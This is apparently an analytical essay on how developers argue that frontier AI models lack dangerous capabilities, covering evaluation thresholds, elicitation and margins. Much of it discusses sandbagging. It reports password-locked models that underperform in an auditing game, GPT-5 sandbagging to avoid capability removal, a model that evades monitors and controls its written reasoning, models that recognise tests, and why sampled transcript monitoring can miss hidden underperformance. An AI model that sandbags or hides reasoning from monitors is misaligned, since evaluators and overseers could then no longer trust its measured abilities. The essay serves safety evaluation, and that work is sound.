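The pass mark depends on what people at different skill levels score. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure these scores experimentally, but warn that participants' motivations and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

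Evaluators have to decide whom to recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, excludes both the least and the most skilled people. It excludes people with no technical training on the grounds that they could not act on a model's guidance. In an inability argument, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a good enough model might coach such people through each step. The paper excludes skilled people on the grounds that they could do harm without the model, so including them would inflate the measured effect. In a trial with a control group, including them seems more likely to shrink the effect, because the model can add little for people who would succeed without it. A better reason to exclude them is that the inability claim is about people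 who lack their skills.

In the cyber example, evaluators need unaided non-experts, non-experts with the model, and apprentices. Suppose they get these results:

- Unaided non-experts solve 10% of the exercises.
- Apprentices solve 35%.
- Non-experts with the model solve 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 37%.

The best estimate of 28% supports the inability claim because it is below 35%, but the interval doesn't rule out a true score of 37%. An author who reported only the estimate would overstate the evidence for the claim.

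About 100 independent attempts would produce an interval this wide. If the score stayed at 28%, about 160 attempts would bring the top of the interval just below 35%. But if each person makes several attempts, the attempts are not independent and the testers need more of them. The 35% is also an estimate. If it came from 100 attempts by apprentices, their lead of 7 percentage points has an interval from roughly −6 to 20, so the assisted non-experts may well be just as good.

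A different pass mark would change the conclusion without changing anything about the model:

| Pass mark | A possible reason for choosing it | Conclusion from 28% (19% to 37%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Weaker apprentices, who could still do damage, score this much | The best estimate is over the mark, and the claim looks false |
| 35% | The average apprentice scores this much | The best estimate is under the mark, but the claim is unproven |
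| 40% | Apprentices score this much with today's AI tools | The whole interval is under the mark, and the results support the claim |

All three reasons are respectable, so the author should choose the mark and explain it before seeing the results.

Developers sometimes change their warning thresholds. In one trial for Opus 4.6, people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a demanding virology protocol with the model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people would meet in practice. Participants averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so both results were above both thresholds. But a later model that averaged 3 failures would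 trigger the old warning and not the new one, so a reviewer would want to see the analysis behind the change.

The two averages are also hard to compare. The groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days and those in the Opus 4.6 trial had three, which might be why the newer model appeared to help less.

Pass marks based on human scores have a further weakness. Someone who answers difficult virology questions correctly has usually spent years in a laboratory, so a person's score indicates practical skill as well as knowledge. A model may have the knowledge without the skill, so a mark that separates human novices from experts may not separate harmless models from dangerous ones.

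### The incentive to choose tasks the model fails

Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators could face commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 exercises and the pass mark is 35%. If the evaluators drop 20 of the exercises it solved, it solves 20 of the remaining 80, or 25%, which is below the pass mark. Retesting the apprentices on the shorter list would lower the pass mark too, but only to the extent that their scores had depended on the dropped exercises.

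Evaluators can bias their choice of tests without acting in bad faith. They have a good reason to retire a test that every new model passes, since it no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had left some biological tests out of the Opus 4.6 card that earlier models had already saturated. But if evaluators keep retiring the tests that models pass, the remaining tests will increasingly be ones that models fail, whether or not they fail for lack of ability. The safety case should therefore list the retired tests with their last scores. Goemans and colleagues also suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks, or following a published standard for designing them.

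### When the model passes

By 2026, developers more often had the opposite problem. Their models passed most of the proxy tests, which left them without the failures that an inability argument needs. These are some of the scores Anthropic reported that year:

| Model | Test | Comparison | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises | None given | About 100%, with up to 30 attempts at each |
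| Opus 4.6, February | Virology questions with images | Experts: 22.1% | 48.3% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Creative biology questions | Biology PhDs: 14%, on a subset | 60.3% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 79% and 90% |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Virology questions with images, updated version | Experts: 22.1% | 58% |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Two long virology tasks | Notable above 80% | 81% and 87% |

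Cybench matters for the running example because Goemans and colleagues named it in 2024 as a possible source of exercises for their template. Anyone who used Cybench to fill in the template for Opus 4.6 would have found it very hard to defend the lower claim, that the model scores below an apprentice.

A model reaches Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold if it substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described its automated tests for this threshold as "now largely saturated" and no longer useful for ruling the capability out. It added that saturation was "not indicative of harm" and meant only that Anthropic could no longer rule out certain abilities that a model might need to reach the threshold.

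The logic is partly right. If R ⇒ T, failing the test rules out R, but passing it doesn't establish whether R is true. Anthropic makes the same point about its creative biology questions. It expects a model that does poorly on them to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but it can't say what score would be worrying.

But a pass is still some evidence of danger unless harmless models pass just as often. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 30% chance of having the real capability, and a model that has it always passes. If half of the models without it also pass, a pass raises the reviewer's estimate to 46%. If 90% of them pass, the estimate rises only to 32%. A developer who dismisses a pass because the test is too easy is claiming that nearly all models without the capability would also pass, and needs evidence for that.

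Even if the developer is right that the tests are too easy to prove danger, that only rebuts the claim that the model is dangerous. The developer still needs new evidence for the inability argument, because the test results no longer support it.

Earlier models' failures still count as evidence of inability if a developer dismisses a later pass because the test is too easy, but not if the test measures the wrong thing. In the September card, Anthropic says it is increasingly concerned that its DNA test is not a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it. In February, this was the only test for the lower threshold that Opus 4.6 failed. This mattered little for Anthropic, which was already treating its models as having that capability, but a developer still claiming inability would have lost the last failed test supporting its claim.

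A similar question arises about a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. With its safeguards removed, the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. If simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones, a low score would have been good evidence of inability, and it is fair to discount a high one. If they differ from real people in ways that don't clearly make them easier or harder to manipulate, a low score would have been inconclusive too. Before running a test, developers should state which way they think it errs, or they will be tempted to believe only the low scores.

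### What developers use instead

One substitute for proxy tests is to ask people who know the work. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Opus 4.6 scored above most of the cutoffs on the short tasks used to test for this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The survey was about the actual job, but the respondents were few and worked for the company that wanted to release the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release it but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

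Trials with people are another substitute. In a trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into two groups and had them write reports on novel biological workflows. The group that used the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet. Anthropic still counted the trial towards its conclusion that the model was below the higher threshold, because the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. With so few participants, the lack of an outstanding plan is weak evidence that the model could never help anyone produce one.

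Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, because experts had observed weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. This is a bottleneck argument, so each weakness counts only if the team using the model could not make up for it. A well-resourced team could hire competent scientists to catch mistakes, so Anthropic would have to show that catching them takes the same rare expertise that the model is supposed to lack.

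Developers can also build harder tests, as Anthropic said it was doing for cyber. This brings back the original difficulty, because a harder test is more likely to be harder than the real task. If a model fails to break into a well-defended simulated network, that is no evidence that it would fail against a water company with an unpatched server.

When none of these substitutes is convincing, the developer can stop claiming inability. Anthropic did this for its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached that threshold, so it treated the model as if it had and relied on safeguards.

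## Showing that the tests brought out what the model can do

Even a well-chosen test only shows what the model did for the people who ran it. In the cyber example, non-experts with the model solved 28% of the exercises and apprentices solved 35%. If an attacker with better tools could score 40% with the same model, the inability claim is false. An inability argument therefore needs an elicitation premise, namely that the measured score is close to the best the named actor could get from the model within the stated budget.

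To put a number on "close", let m be the measured score and b the best score the actor could get. The author has to defend a figure g such that b − m ≤ g. With apprentices at 35%, the argument fails if g is 7 points or more, even before allowing for chance variation in the scores. A margin can cover this gap only if someone has estimated roughly how large it is.

Goemans and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of a gap. In ordinary under-elicitation, the testers used worse prompts, tools or training than the actor could. In sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms. More work by the testers shrinks the first kind of gap but may not affect the second, so the two require different evidence.

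### Evidence of effort

The evidence against ordinary under-elicitation is a record of what the testers tried. At the most demanding standard, Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds, using practice tasks kept separate from the final test. After each round, the testers look for spurious failures, which are unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a command the software cut off halfway. They stop when they find no more of these and further work brings little improvement. Independent reviewers then check the report and the transcripts.

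A reviewer can learn more from the scores after each round than from the final score alone. Suppose one team's scores over four rounds are 15%, 23%, 27% and 28%, and another's are 15%, 20%, 24% and 28%. The first team has nearly stopped improving, while the second is still gaining four points a round and would pass the apprentices after two more rounds at that rate. Even the first team has shown only that it has run out of ideas, so Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to watch public leaderboards and developer forums for techniques that work on similar models. They concede that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

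Refusals also lower scores, so developers can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence operation. The helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run one, and the fully trained model continued to refuse.

### How much effort the actor makes necessary

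The amount of elicitation needed depends on the actor in the threat model. A nation state with a private database of vulnerabilities could get more out of the model than the testers did, because it could use the database to give the model better demonstrations, which can improve performance.

The author can sometimes estimate the difference. Balesni and colleagues accept extrapolation from the observed score to the model's ceiling if the author knows how to do it. Suppose the testers fine-tune the model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 solved exercises, and it then scores 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%. Each doubling of the data adds four points. If the trend continued, an actor with 6,400 examples of the same quality would reach 40%, well above the apprentices. The estimate is rough, since the trend might flatten and the private examples might be better than the testers' own. But it shows that a score of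 28% can support an inability claim about an actor with 800 examples even when the trend contradicts that claim for an actor with 6,400.

The technical non-expert has no such database but could download a model that somebody else had fine-tuned on one.

Outside evaluators can have less access to a model than the attackers they stand in for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access, from "black-box" with minimal information to "white-box" with comprehensive information. If an evaluator can only send prompts but an attacker has the weights and can fine-tune the model, the evaluator's failure to bring out an ability is weak evidence that the attacker would also fail.

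### The argument from fine-tuning

A record of the testers' effort does not rule out sandbagging, because scores can also level off when a model is holding back. Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging: the model is unable to sandbag, monitoring would have caught it doing so, or the testers took measures that prevent sandbagging.

The main preventive measure is fine-tuning. Testers collect examples of the task done well, train the model on them, and then test it on new tasks of the same kind. A model that has learned to do the training tasks well should find it very hard to feign inability on test tasks drawn from the same source. If it still fails, the failure is probably genuine. Balesni and colleagues attach three conditions:

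1. The model does not resist the training.
2. The demonstrations are at least as good as the model's own best work.
3. The demonstrations suit the model's way of solving the task.

The first condition matters most when the model fails even on the training examples, because it might be unable to learn them or might be resisting the training. In theory, a model could manipulate its own training so that its behaviour doesn't change. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought this might be far beyond the systems that existed then.

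Training and test situations are harder to match in tasks with many steps. In a multiple-choice test, the questions for both can come from the same source, but in a long hacking exercise, the model's own earlier actions soon create situations unlike any in the demonstrations. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice the difference and underperform despite the training.

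The second condition fails if the examples come from a model that was itself sandbagging, or from people less skilled than the model. An author who only wants to rule out sandbagging above a threshold can use weaker demonstrations, as long as they reach that threshold. If the threshold is set at an apprentice's level, a model with an expert's ability that learned to match apprentices' demonstrations would reach it, and the inability claim would correctly fail. But weaker demonstrations do not rule out ordinary under-elicitation, because a model that copies imperfectly might score 28% after learning from apprentices and 45% after learning from experts.

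To illustrate the third condition, Balesni and colleagues describe a model that could solve physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If all the fine-tuning demonstrations are derivations, training makes the model less likely to try simulations. If the model was much better at simulations, the fine-tuning has hidden part of its ability.

Developers can also partially check for sandbagging by looking at the trend in scores across models. If successive models in a family score 10%, 16% and 22%, and a larger one scores 12%, developers should find out why. This check only works if the ability grows predictably and the models differ only in size and computing power. It would also miss a sandbagging model whose score still fit the trend.

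### An experiment with models that underperform

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested these ideas in a contest between two teams from the AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models had the ability they were hiding. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team, which did not have the password, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

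In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. One of those three was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so it found the model's genuine mistakes suspicious. Testers can therefore mistake real inability for sandbagging, as well as the reverse.

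In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning them on a single correct demonstration of a task exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still got only two of the five right. The other sandbagger underperformed only on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. Taylor and colleagues later ran that training and found that one demonstration raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points.

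Several of the results bear directly on the fine-tuning argument:

- Training on the tested task restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but training on other tasks did nothing for the one that underperformed selectively. For the cyber example, the testers should therefore train on the kinds of exercises they use.
- Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve the sandbaggers' scores, although earlier studies had found that it could. A developer that tests a helpful-only model has dealt with refusals but not necessarily with sandbagging.
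- Harmless models sometimes improved after training too, by 10 points in one case. That makes it hard to tell who was sandbagging, but an inability argument doesn't depend on knowing. If one demonstration raises the score, an attacker could use one as well, so the higher score is the one to compare with the threshold.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by training on the tested tasks, because removal proved easier than detection. They also warn against relying too heavily on their result, because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, the tests had clear right answers, and a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. For open-ended work such as research, people may be unable to write good demonstrations to train on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts,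 is an alternative when testers can judge the output, but there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a good attempt.

### The circularity

Another of the three arguments is that the model cannot sandbag. To sandbag, a model must work out that a poor score would serve its goals and act on that without being detected. A developer could test for this kind of reasoning and, if the model failed, conclude that its other failures were not deliberate.

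Assuming that the model cannot sandbag is legitimate when defending the results of the cyber exercises. It becomes circular when the tests measure the abilities that sandbagging itself requires, as Balesni and colleagues point out in a footnote. Failing those tests shows that the model cannot sandbag only if it was not sandbagging during them. Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's failures at stealth and situational awareness, so a defence of those results cannot assume that the model was unable to sandbag.

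The cyber argument has the same problem if it relies on the scheming tests to defend the cyber scores. It then needs independent evidence that the scheming results are sound, such as evidence from fine-tuning on those tests or from monitoring. Anthropic at least raised the question in a risk report that claims a model has limited hidden reasoning and limited agentic capabilities, where one heading under that claim is "Could this picture be distorted by sandbagging?"

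Monitoring depends on being able to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a monitor can search it for an intention to underperform. Balesni and colleagues considered this workable if a model could scheme only by reasoning openly in the text. They thought monitoring would be much harder to defend if the model could disguise that reasoning, and impossible to defend with the methods of 2024 if the model could scheme without writing anything down.

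### When a model can recognise a test

Once a model can recognise a test and knows how to underperform, an argument about its abilities also needs a premise about its motives.

Suppose a test always reveals a certain ability if a model has it and tries, and a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has it. If the model is certain to try, a failure reduces the 30% to zero. If the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hold back, a failure only reduces it to about 8%. At a 50% chance of holding back, the figure is about 18%. Because the test already reveals the ability whenever the model tries, lowering these figures requires evidence that the model was trying.

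In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged frontier models "very unlikely to be capable of such deceptive behaviour". Evidence against this appeared within a year. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. It also found that goals supplied in the prompt strongly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour. These results show that a model can sandbag strategically when the situation gives it a reason, but not that it does so in ordinary capability tests.

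Models have also become better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell evaluation transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family.

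Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unasked. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could sandbag on the test of whether it recognises tests, so the circularity arises here too.

Other studies count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives later figures, some of them from Apollo Research:

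| Comparison | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental training run, early and late versions | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Apollo Research's tests, at the same reasoning effort | 27.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. At its maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo Research's samples. Any of these figures could be too low as a measure of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

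A model may recognise that a capture-the-flag exercise is a test and still try just as hard, or even cheat to get a better score. But awareness can change behaviour. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions because it reasoned about being evaluated. Because Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra's tendency to deceive and sabotage, and saw high rates of evaluation awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A developer who cites good behaviour in tests as proof that the model was trying faces the same difficulty.

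### What monitoring can still show

To look for sandbagging or refusals in Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous capability evaluations, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumed only that a sandbagging model would probably reveal itself in its reasoning at least once, not that it would always do so.

Such a sample is more likely to reveal sandbagging if the sandbagging is widespread. Suppose a sandbagging model leaves a detectable sign in 1% of the transcripts in which it holds back. If it held back in all 1,000 sampled transcripts, a perfect checker would almost certainly find at least one sign. If it held back only in the 50 transcripts about one dangerous skill, the checker would have about a 60% chance of finding none. An author who relies on this check should therefore sample heavily from the tests that support the inability claim.

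Models that sandbag may also be becoming less likely to show visible signs of it. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models of the day probably could not sandbag undetected without special training, though they gave no strong assurance of this. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when simply instructed to, and evade monitors designed to catch it. Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and had much more control over the reasoning it did write. When told to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of chains of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

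These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. They still weaken the monitoring argument, which has to hold even if the model is trying to hide something. OpenAI is somewhat reassured because it found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the claim that Astra cannot do this is unjustified. That claim is itself an inability claim, based on tests of a model that can underperform without its monitors noticing.

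Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. A model that hides an ability from everyone also hides it from attackers, but one that underperforms only when it recognises a test might give attackers its full ability. Even an ability hidden from everyone may be easy to recover, since a single demonstration was enough in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

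## Setting the margin and the period for which the claim holds

A margin is the distance between measured capability and the threshold. An author keeps one to allow for measurement error and later gains in capability. Non-experts using the model score 28% and the threshold is the apprentices' score of 35%, so the margin is 7 percentage points.

In the cyber example, the margin has to absorb several kinds of error:

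- The testers may have used worse prompts or tools than an attacker would.
- Somebody may publish better scaffolding after the release.
- Somebody may fine-tune the model, or the model may go on learning in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it was not aware of before.
- The test may be harder than the real task in some respect.

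A margin can't make up for an untested route, because there is no score to apply the margin to. It also gives little protection against sandbagging unless the author can put an upper limit on how much ability the model might be hiding.

### Measuring the distance

A single pass-or-fail test shows that a model failed but not by how much. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing the model on component tasks and on easier versions of the dangerous task. For the cyber example, an author might use four tasks: explain a published flaw, exploit that flaw on a practice machine, find an unreported flaw in a small program, and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network. If the model can do only the first two, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the second and the fourth.

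This ranks the tasks but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Getting from the second task to the fourth might take years of progress or just one better prompt. Clymer and colleagues say developers would ideally measure the capability on a continuous scale.

A percentage score is continuous, but a change in the score may not reflect how much the model has improved. A small improvement could raise the score from 28% to 50% if many exercises in the suite were only slightly too hard for the model, while a large improvement might leave it at 28% if the remaining exercises were all far too hard.

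METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour.

The threshold has to be measured in the same kind of hours as METR's figures. METR's experts start each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. If a security manager calls an attack "a day's work", the manager may mean a day for someone who already knows the system, which could be several days on METR's scale.

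The reliability level matters even more. According to METR (2026), which sets out the fitted curve, the chance of success on a task of length t works out as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and the dangerous tasks take eight. That looks like a comfortable margin, but with β equal to 1, the model would still succeed at 11% of the eight-hour tasks. With β equal to 2, it would succeed at 1.5%.

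An 11% success rate could mean that the model has an 11% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in nine. METR found a mixture of the two for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks and always succeeded on another third. An attacker who is free to choose a target might need only one task that the model always completes, so an author should look at the success rate on the easiest eight-hour tasks as well as the average.

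Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no capability scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. If so, nobody can say that a model is "eight times less capable" than a dangerous one. A safety case can make the weaker claim that the margin is larger than the errors on the same scale. But the error sizes then have to stay valid all the way up to the threshold. Better scaffolding that turned a one-hour model into a two-hour model wouldn't necessarily turn a four-hour model into an eight-hour one, because the effect could be smaller or larger.

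### One margin, several defeaters

Goemans and colleagues use a conservative threshold to answer two defeaters: secret improvements in how people use a model, and a nation state's private data for fine-tuning. In both cases, they say that "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds can serve as a mitigation measure", but they don't say how conservative the thresholds need to be.

Each answer is reasonable alone. But suppose secret scaffolding could double a model's time horizon and private data could double it again. A threshold set at half the dangerous level covers either advantage alone, but a nation state might have both, which would quadruple the measured time horizon. A reviewer who checked the defeaters one at a time would find an adequate answer to each and miss that the author had used the same margin twice.

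The combined gain can also be overestimated. If scaffolding and fine-tuning fix the same weakness, such as stopping tasks too early, their combined gain is less than fourfold. An author who claims a smaller total for this reason needs evidence that the gains overlap, such as tests of a fine-tuned model with and without the scaffolding.

### A margin budget

Writing the allowances down as a budget prevents the same part of the margin from being used twice. Suppose a developer has concluded that a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon on security tasks reaches 8 hours, and that the new model's horizon is 1 hour. The margin is then a factor of 8. The allowances below are invented.

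| Item | Allowance | Time horizon after the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | | 1 hour |
| Weak elicitation | 2x | 2 hours |
| Better tools after release | 2x | 4 hours |
| Errors in the proxy tasks | 1.5x | 6 hours |
| Threshold | | 8 hours |

The allowances multiply to 6x, which leaves a factor of 8/6, or about 1.33. Modification has no separate allowance, so the 2x for better tools has to cover fine-tuned versions of the model that other people publish.

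The measurement is also uncertain. If the confidence interval spans a factor of two, from about 0.71 to 1.41 hours, the model's true value could be 1.41 hours. Multiplying that by 6 gives about 8.5 hours, which is over the threshold. If the interval extends to 2 hours, the result is 12 hours. The budget fails in both cases, even though the best estimate was one-eighth of the threshold.

This doesn't count the same error twice. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, so they reflect chance variation in which tasks were in the suite and how each attempt went. They don't account for the possibility that every attempt used poor scaffolding, or for some choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to about a fifth. That error was on the safe side because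 it overstated what the models could do, but one of similar size in the other direction would use up more than half of the remaining 1.33x.

An author might object that the errors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. If the errors were independent, and each allowance were the upper end of a range centred on no error, the author could combine the allowances using the standard statistical method for independent uncertainties. The three allowances and the interval up to 1.41 hours would then come to about 3x instead of 8.5x, and the claim would hold easily.

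That calculation suits the random variation in which tasks a test suite includes, but it fits the other items badly because their effects run in one direction. Weak elicitation can only make the score too low, and tools will almost certainly improve after release. An author who expects a 1.5x gain from better tools should multiply by the full 1.5 and use the calculation only for the uncertainty around that figure.

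### When the suite has too few hard tasks

When METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

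Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval around its estimate of 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours. This uncertainty matters more for an inability argument than for most uses of METR's chart, because the argument depends on the upper limit.

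Five tasks are too few to put a tight upper limit on the model's success rate, even if the model failed them all. If the tasks are treated as independent samples, five failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 45%.

The suite therefore limits the margins that a developer can demonstrate. To keep the 6x budget, a model that measured 12 hours would need a threshold of at least 72 hours. Most of the range between those figures is above 16 hours, where the suite can't show how much harder the tasks get or how a small improvement in the model would change its results. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known models at the time, but couldn't support precise comparisons or extrapolations. With a threshold of 16 hours, the same budget would require a model to measure below about 2 hours 40 minutes.

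METR published results from a newer suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

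The longer tasks raise the measurement ceiling, but the models have improved too. For a model at the level of one 40-hour working week, a 6x margin requires a threshold of 240 hours, or six working weeks. Estimates of task length also become less certain as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that completion times for the earlier suite's long tasks were more often guessed than measured. If a "40-hour" task actually takes an expert 25 hours, the error budget should include that difference.

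The new suite also contains tasks at which models do very badly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is evidence of inability, but it doesn't establish a margin, because a score of zero doesn't show how close the best design came to being useful. To rely on this weakness, an author would need to test models on easier versions of the task, such as improving a flawed evaluation that a person had written.

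### Hours on one set of tasks and hours on another

Part of the budget covers errors in the proxy, which recent evidence suggests can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These results fall far short of what a time horizon of a working week would imply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

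If security work resembled OpenAI's research in this respect, a model that fails one-hour test tasks would do even worse at real one-hour tasks, and the author could drop the 1.5x allowance. But success rates in OpenAI's research ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. An attack might consist mainly of the kind of work that models do well, so the author needs a comparison on security tasks before dropping the allowance.

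The threshold and the measurement have to come from the same kind of task. If a developer set the threshold using real attacks but measured the model on tidy exercises, the difference between the two figures would not be a meaningful margin, because hours of work on the two kinds of task are not comparable.

### How long the claim lasts

The 2x allowance for better tools holds only for a limited time, so every margin implies an expiry date. To calculate that date, the author needs to know how fast new tools improve a model whose weights stay the same. The author can estimate this by retesting an older model with the latest scaffolding. METR's trend is unsuitable because it compares successive models, and most of the progress it measures could come from training.

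Let M be the margin, E the allowance for elicitation, X the allowance for the proxy, I the top of the measurement interval divided by the estimate, and D the time in which new tools double the time horizon of an unchanged model. The claim then lasts for

T = D × log₂(M / (E × X × I)).

With M = 8, E = 2 and X = 1.5, as in the budget above:

| Top of the interval | Margin left for later tools | Claim lasts, if D is 12 months | Claim lasts, if D is 6 months |
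|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (no measurement error) | 2.67x | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.41 hours | 1.89x | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 hours | 1.33x | 5 months | 2.5 months |

The dates are only as accurate as the estimate of D, and people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. She was predicting the performance of new models rather than improvements to an old one, but forecasts of D deserve no more confidence than hers.

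A developer can also estimate future capabilities by extrapolating from the relationship between training compute and performance, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. This helps if the developer plans to keep training the model, but it gives little information about what outsiders will build around a finished model.

If the developer publishes the weights, the claim needs to hold for as long as anyone can run the model. No finite margin is enough if tools keep doubling the model's time horizon, so the author needs a reason to think the gains will level off below the threshold. A very weak model's lack of basic knowledge might be such a reason.

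### Rules for retesting

The time premise can be an expiry date, a trigger for new tests, or both. A retesting rule also shows how large a margin the developer needs, because the margin has to cover everything that could change before the next result.

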